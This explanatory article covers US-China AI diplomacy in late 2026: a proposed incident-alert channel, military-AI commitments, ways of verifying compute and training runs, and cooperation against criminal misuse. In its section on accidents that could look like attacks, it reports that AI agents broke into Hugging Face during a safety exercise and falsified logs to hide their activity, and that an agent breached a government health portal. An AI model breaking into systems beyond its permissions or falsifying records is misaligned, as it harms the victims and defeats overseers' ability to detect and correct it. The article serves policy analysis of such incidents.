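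The difference is harmless if both sides mean AI in general. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond any existing system. An official who didn't want to report a malfunctioning hacking agent could argue that it wasn't superintelligent, so the channel needs a definition that works in both languages.

### What happened in November

Bessent set out the American plans in a speech in New York on 10 November, and the Treasury released the prepared text. He expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgement in command of the technology, and to set up a direct channel through which either could promptly alert the other to serious incidents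 involving its models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). A week later, nobody had announced who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timetable (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

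It is less clear whether the dialogue itself took place. By 21 November neither government had published a date, a list of delegates or a joint text for a separate session. If officials met, they may have been trade negotiators, since researchers at Fudan University cite a Reuters report that the two trade teams now coordinate AI issues. Trade teams talk often, which helps, but they would need engineers to understand a report about a runaway AI agent.

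The most specific result is the agreement on military AI that Bessent described on 20 November. According to Reuters, he first told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The second version would not cover an individual drone strike. "Involved" is also weaker than the Lima statement's "human control", because an officer who barely glances at each target is still involved in every strike.

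The public evidence for this agreement comes from the American side. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but its account of his remarks doesn't mention military operations.

### How an accident could look like an attack

In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites both as the kind of incident the new channel might handle.

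OpenAI dated the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July in its technical report. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

If the agents had entered a hospital network in Shanghai instead, investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, traffic from American servers and falsified logs, which they would normally take as signs of a state operation. They would also have remembered China's earlier accusations against the NSA. If Beijing had asked Washington during that first week, American officials could truthfully have said they knew nothing, but they would say the same about a real NSA operation. An American water company that found a runaway Chinese agent in its network would have the same difficulty.

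An early warning from the other government could help investigators distinguish a deliberate attack from a company's loss of control over an AI agent. Suppose they initially think an attack is 80 percent likely (all numbers here are invented). A denial after they complain doesn't change that estimate. A warning before they complain is better evidence, because it would ruin a real operation. If an attacker would send such a warning 5 percent of the time, and a government whose company had lost control of an agent would send it 50 percent of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate from 80 to 29 percent.

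A government that had ordered a break-in could also blame a runaway AI agent once investigators were close to finding the intruder. A claim of malfunction would be much more convincing if it came with the developer's logs, which outside specialists could compare with the traces on the victim's network.

### How an incident channel would work

Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. Washington can't warn Beijing about an agent that OpenAI hasn't reported. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but it normally allows them 15 days, and its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. China's rules on network incidents require reports within hours, but they mainly apply to the organisation whose network is affected, which may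 not be the developer whose agent caused the incident.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them. Chan's might have excluded the Hugging Face break-in, even though a foreign victim could easily misinterpret that sort of incident.

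Two levels of notice would avoid both problems. Technical staff could exchange routine notices about intrusions that did little damage, while reports of incidents that threatened lives would go straight to senior officials. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes alerting both leaders quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Triolo suggests that the technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The hotline would need named contacts, phone numbers and regular drills so that someone answers when the other side calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused.

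The last difficulty is protecting secrets, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well both sides do it. A useful warning has to include the addresses of the agent's servers and the times it was active, so that the victim can find it. It might also have to identify the software flaw that the agent used. If nobody has fixed the flaw, the warning gives the other government's hackers a new way to break into computers. Officials could send the addresses and times at once and withhold details of the flaw until a fix is ready, but that would leave the victim exposed for longer.

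### What inspectors could verify

An incident channel carries only what a government chooses to report. Inspection would let the other side check, but no agreement between the two countries provides for inspecting AI. Bessent's exchange of testing practices comes closest. Inspectors could in principle look at four things:

| Method | What it would reveal | How a state could evade it | Secrets at risk |
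|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most compute a country could use | Smuggle, make or rent chips without declaring them | Where the chips are and which kinds are scarce |
| Watching large data centres | Location, size and power use | Spread the work over small sites or sites abroad | Few from orbit; a visit would show the layout and weak points |
| Checking training runs | How much compute went into a model | Split a run, disguise it as other work or distil a rival's model | Training methods, data and perhaps the model itself |
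| Testing models jointly | What a submitted model can do and will refuse | Submit a weaker model or remove its safeguards later | The testers' questions and the model's weaknesses |

Counting chips is easiest at the factory, because few companies can make advanced ones, and much harder once the chips are on the market. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 chips. CNAS's middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, enough for 68 clusters of that size. Newer frontier systems need far more chips, but a count that left out a smuggling network's chips could still miss a serious project.

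Large data centres are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a city and turn nearly all of it into heat. Satellites can find them without anyone's permission. American and Soviet satellites did similar work in the Cold War, and in 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's. But satellites can't show what the computers are doing. Visits inside also carry a risk, because foreign inspectors would see where the power and cooling are most vulnerable, which could help their government plan sabotage.

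Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to check training runs in "What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?" (2023). Each chip would regularly store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and its owner would keep a full record of the training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the record really produced them. If a forbidden run used a share f of the declared chips, and inspectors examined n of them, the chance of finding at least one would be:

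1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 percent of the chips took part in the run, checking 100 chips would catch it 63 percent of the time, and checking 300 would catch it 95 percent of the time. Inspectors therefore wouldn't need to check every chip. But the sample would include only declared chips, so it would miss any in an undeclared building.

Both countries would also have to trust the device that keeps the logs. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Beijing would be wary of American chips that recorded their owners' work, as Washington would be of Huawei's. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem, using devices that measure a warhead but show only a red or green light. An AI version could report whether a run had exceeded an agreed limit without revealing the model, if specialists from both countries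 built it together.

Joint testing would be the easiest of the four to start, since Britain and the United States have already tested Kimi K3 together. Beijing would probably learn more from joint tests than Washington would, unless Chinese companies also submitted unreleased models. CAISI can already download and test Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese testers need an American company's permission to examine its closed models properly. Exchanging methods, as Bessent proposes, avoids some of this imbalance and reveals less about who is ahead.

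### Why models already built are harder to inspect

The first three methods work best on training because a new frontier system needs a great many chips running for weeks or months. Two governments that wanted to limit the size of training runs could at least detect the largest violations. The limit would miss further training of an existing model, such as Z.ai's work on GLM-5.3, if that training used little compute.

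A finished model leaves much less to find. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh plutonium, but nobody can prove that no other copy of a file exists. Destroying the declared copies would therefore be only symbolic, and it would be pointless for an open-weight model, because others may already have downloaded it.

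The number of chips still limits some kinds of misuse. Mass surveillance would need enough computing power for inspectors to notice, even if they couldn't tell what data was being processed. Hacking needs far less computing power. At $85 each, AISI's highest price for a long simulated attack, the computing for a campaign against 30 organisations would cost about $2,600. A real campaign might cost many times more and still need only one room of computers.

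To rule out misuse, inspectors would have to read what officials ask their models to do. A spy agency's questions reveal its targets, its sources and what it doesn't know, so neither the NSA nor the Ministry of State Security would show them to a rival. Even if inspectors could read every request on every declared computer, they would miss an officer using an undeclared laptop or a foreign account. Inspectors looking for repression at home would also need to be admitted by the government they were investigating.

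### The sceptics' case

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that cooperation is difficult because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

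Dodge and Hochberg go further and expect Beijing to sign an AI treaty and then cheat. Sceptics like them can point to China's record. In September 2015 Xi said at the White House that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and within three years it had reportedly put missiles there. On the same visit he and Obama renounced the theft of trade secrets by hacking, and in 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China was well beyond the bounds of that agreement. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms-control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan.

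The hacking example is less clear than sceptics suggest. The security company FireEye counted about 60 break-ins a month by suspected Chinese groups in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. The decline began before Xi's promise, so the promise can't explain all of it. But Beijing may have held back for a time because it feared American sanctions.

Chinese officials could make their own list. The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. In 2026 it tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, although it had made no promise in September to leave them unchanged.

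Both lists are better arguments against unverified promises than against agreements in general. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted its inspectors, though Washington still questions whether China fully complies. Sceptics would be right to dismiss an AI agreement that depended on trust. A limit on the largest data centres would be easier to defend, because American satellites could check some of China's compliance without relying on Beijing's honesty.

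Sceptics also worry that Washington might mistake a friendly conversation for safety and relax its own defences. Bessent evidently doesn't intend to relax them. In the same interview in which he described the agreement on military AI, he called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Trump likes to announce successes, and his "joint guardrails" had no content when he announced them.

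### Cooperation against non-state misuse

The most promising subject for the talks may be criminals and terrorists, because each government would gain from stopping them even if it expected the worst of the other. A gang that shuts down hospitals in Shanghai could do the same in Chicago. Sam Bresnick of CSET suggests starting with a simple conversation about how each country sees AI's risks and what it can do about them within its own system.

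The two countries have some recent cooperation to build on. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that joint work against drugs and telecom fraud had brought good results. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, cites fentanyl as proof that practical cooperation can work, in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The claim that 97 percent less fentanyl now enters the United States by sea is Trump's own. Such cooperation is also fragile. In August 2022 Beijing suspended work on narcotics because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan, and the work did not resume for more than a year.

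The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches used both Chinese and American AI, so police in the two countries could help each other investigate. Chinese police could look into the Guangdong security researcher whose CV the attacker was writing, and American companies may have records of the accounts behind the requests. Neither country's investigators can easily get both kinds of evidence alone. If the attacker ran a model on their own machine, its developer might have no records of its use.

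Preventive measures would be harder to arrange but more useful. Both governments could require DNA synthesis companies to check each order against the same list of dangerous sequences. They could also agree on tests that an open-weight model should pass before release, although these tests would not stop either state from misusing the model.

The two countries would still have to agree on who counts as a criminal. Beijing has used terrorism charges against Uyghurs for peaceful religious practice and contact with relatives abroad, so an American agency that shared data on "terrorist use of AI" could end up helping the Chinese police with repression. Agreeing on a list of acts would be safer than agreeing on a list of people or groups. American investigators could then help trace whoever shut down a Chinese hospital without giving Beijing the names of people who organised a march.
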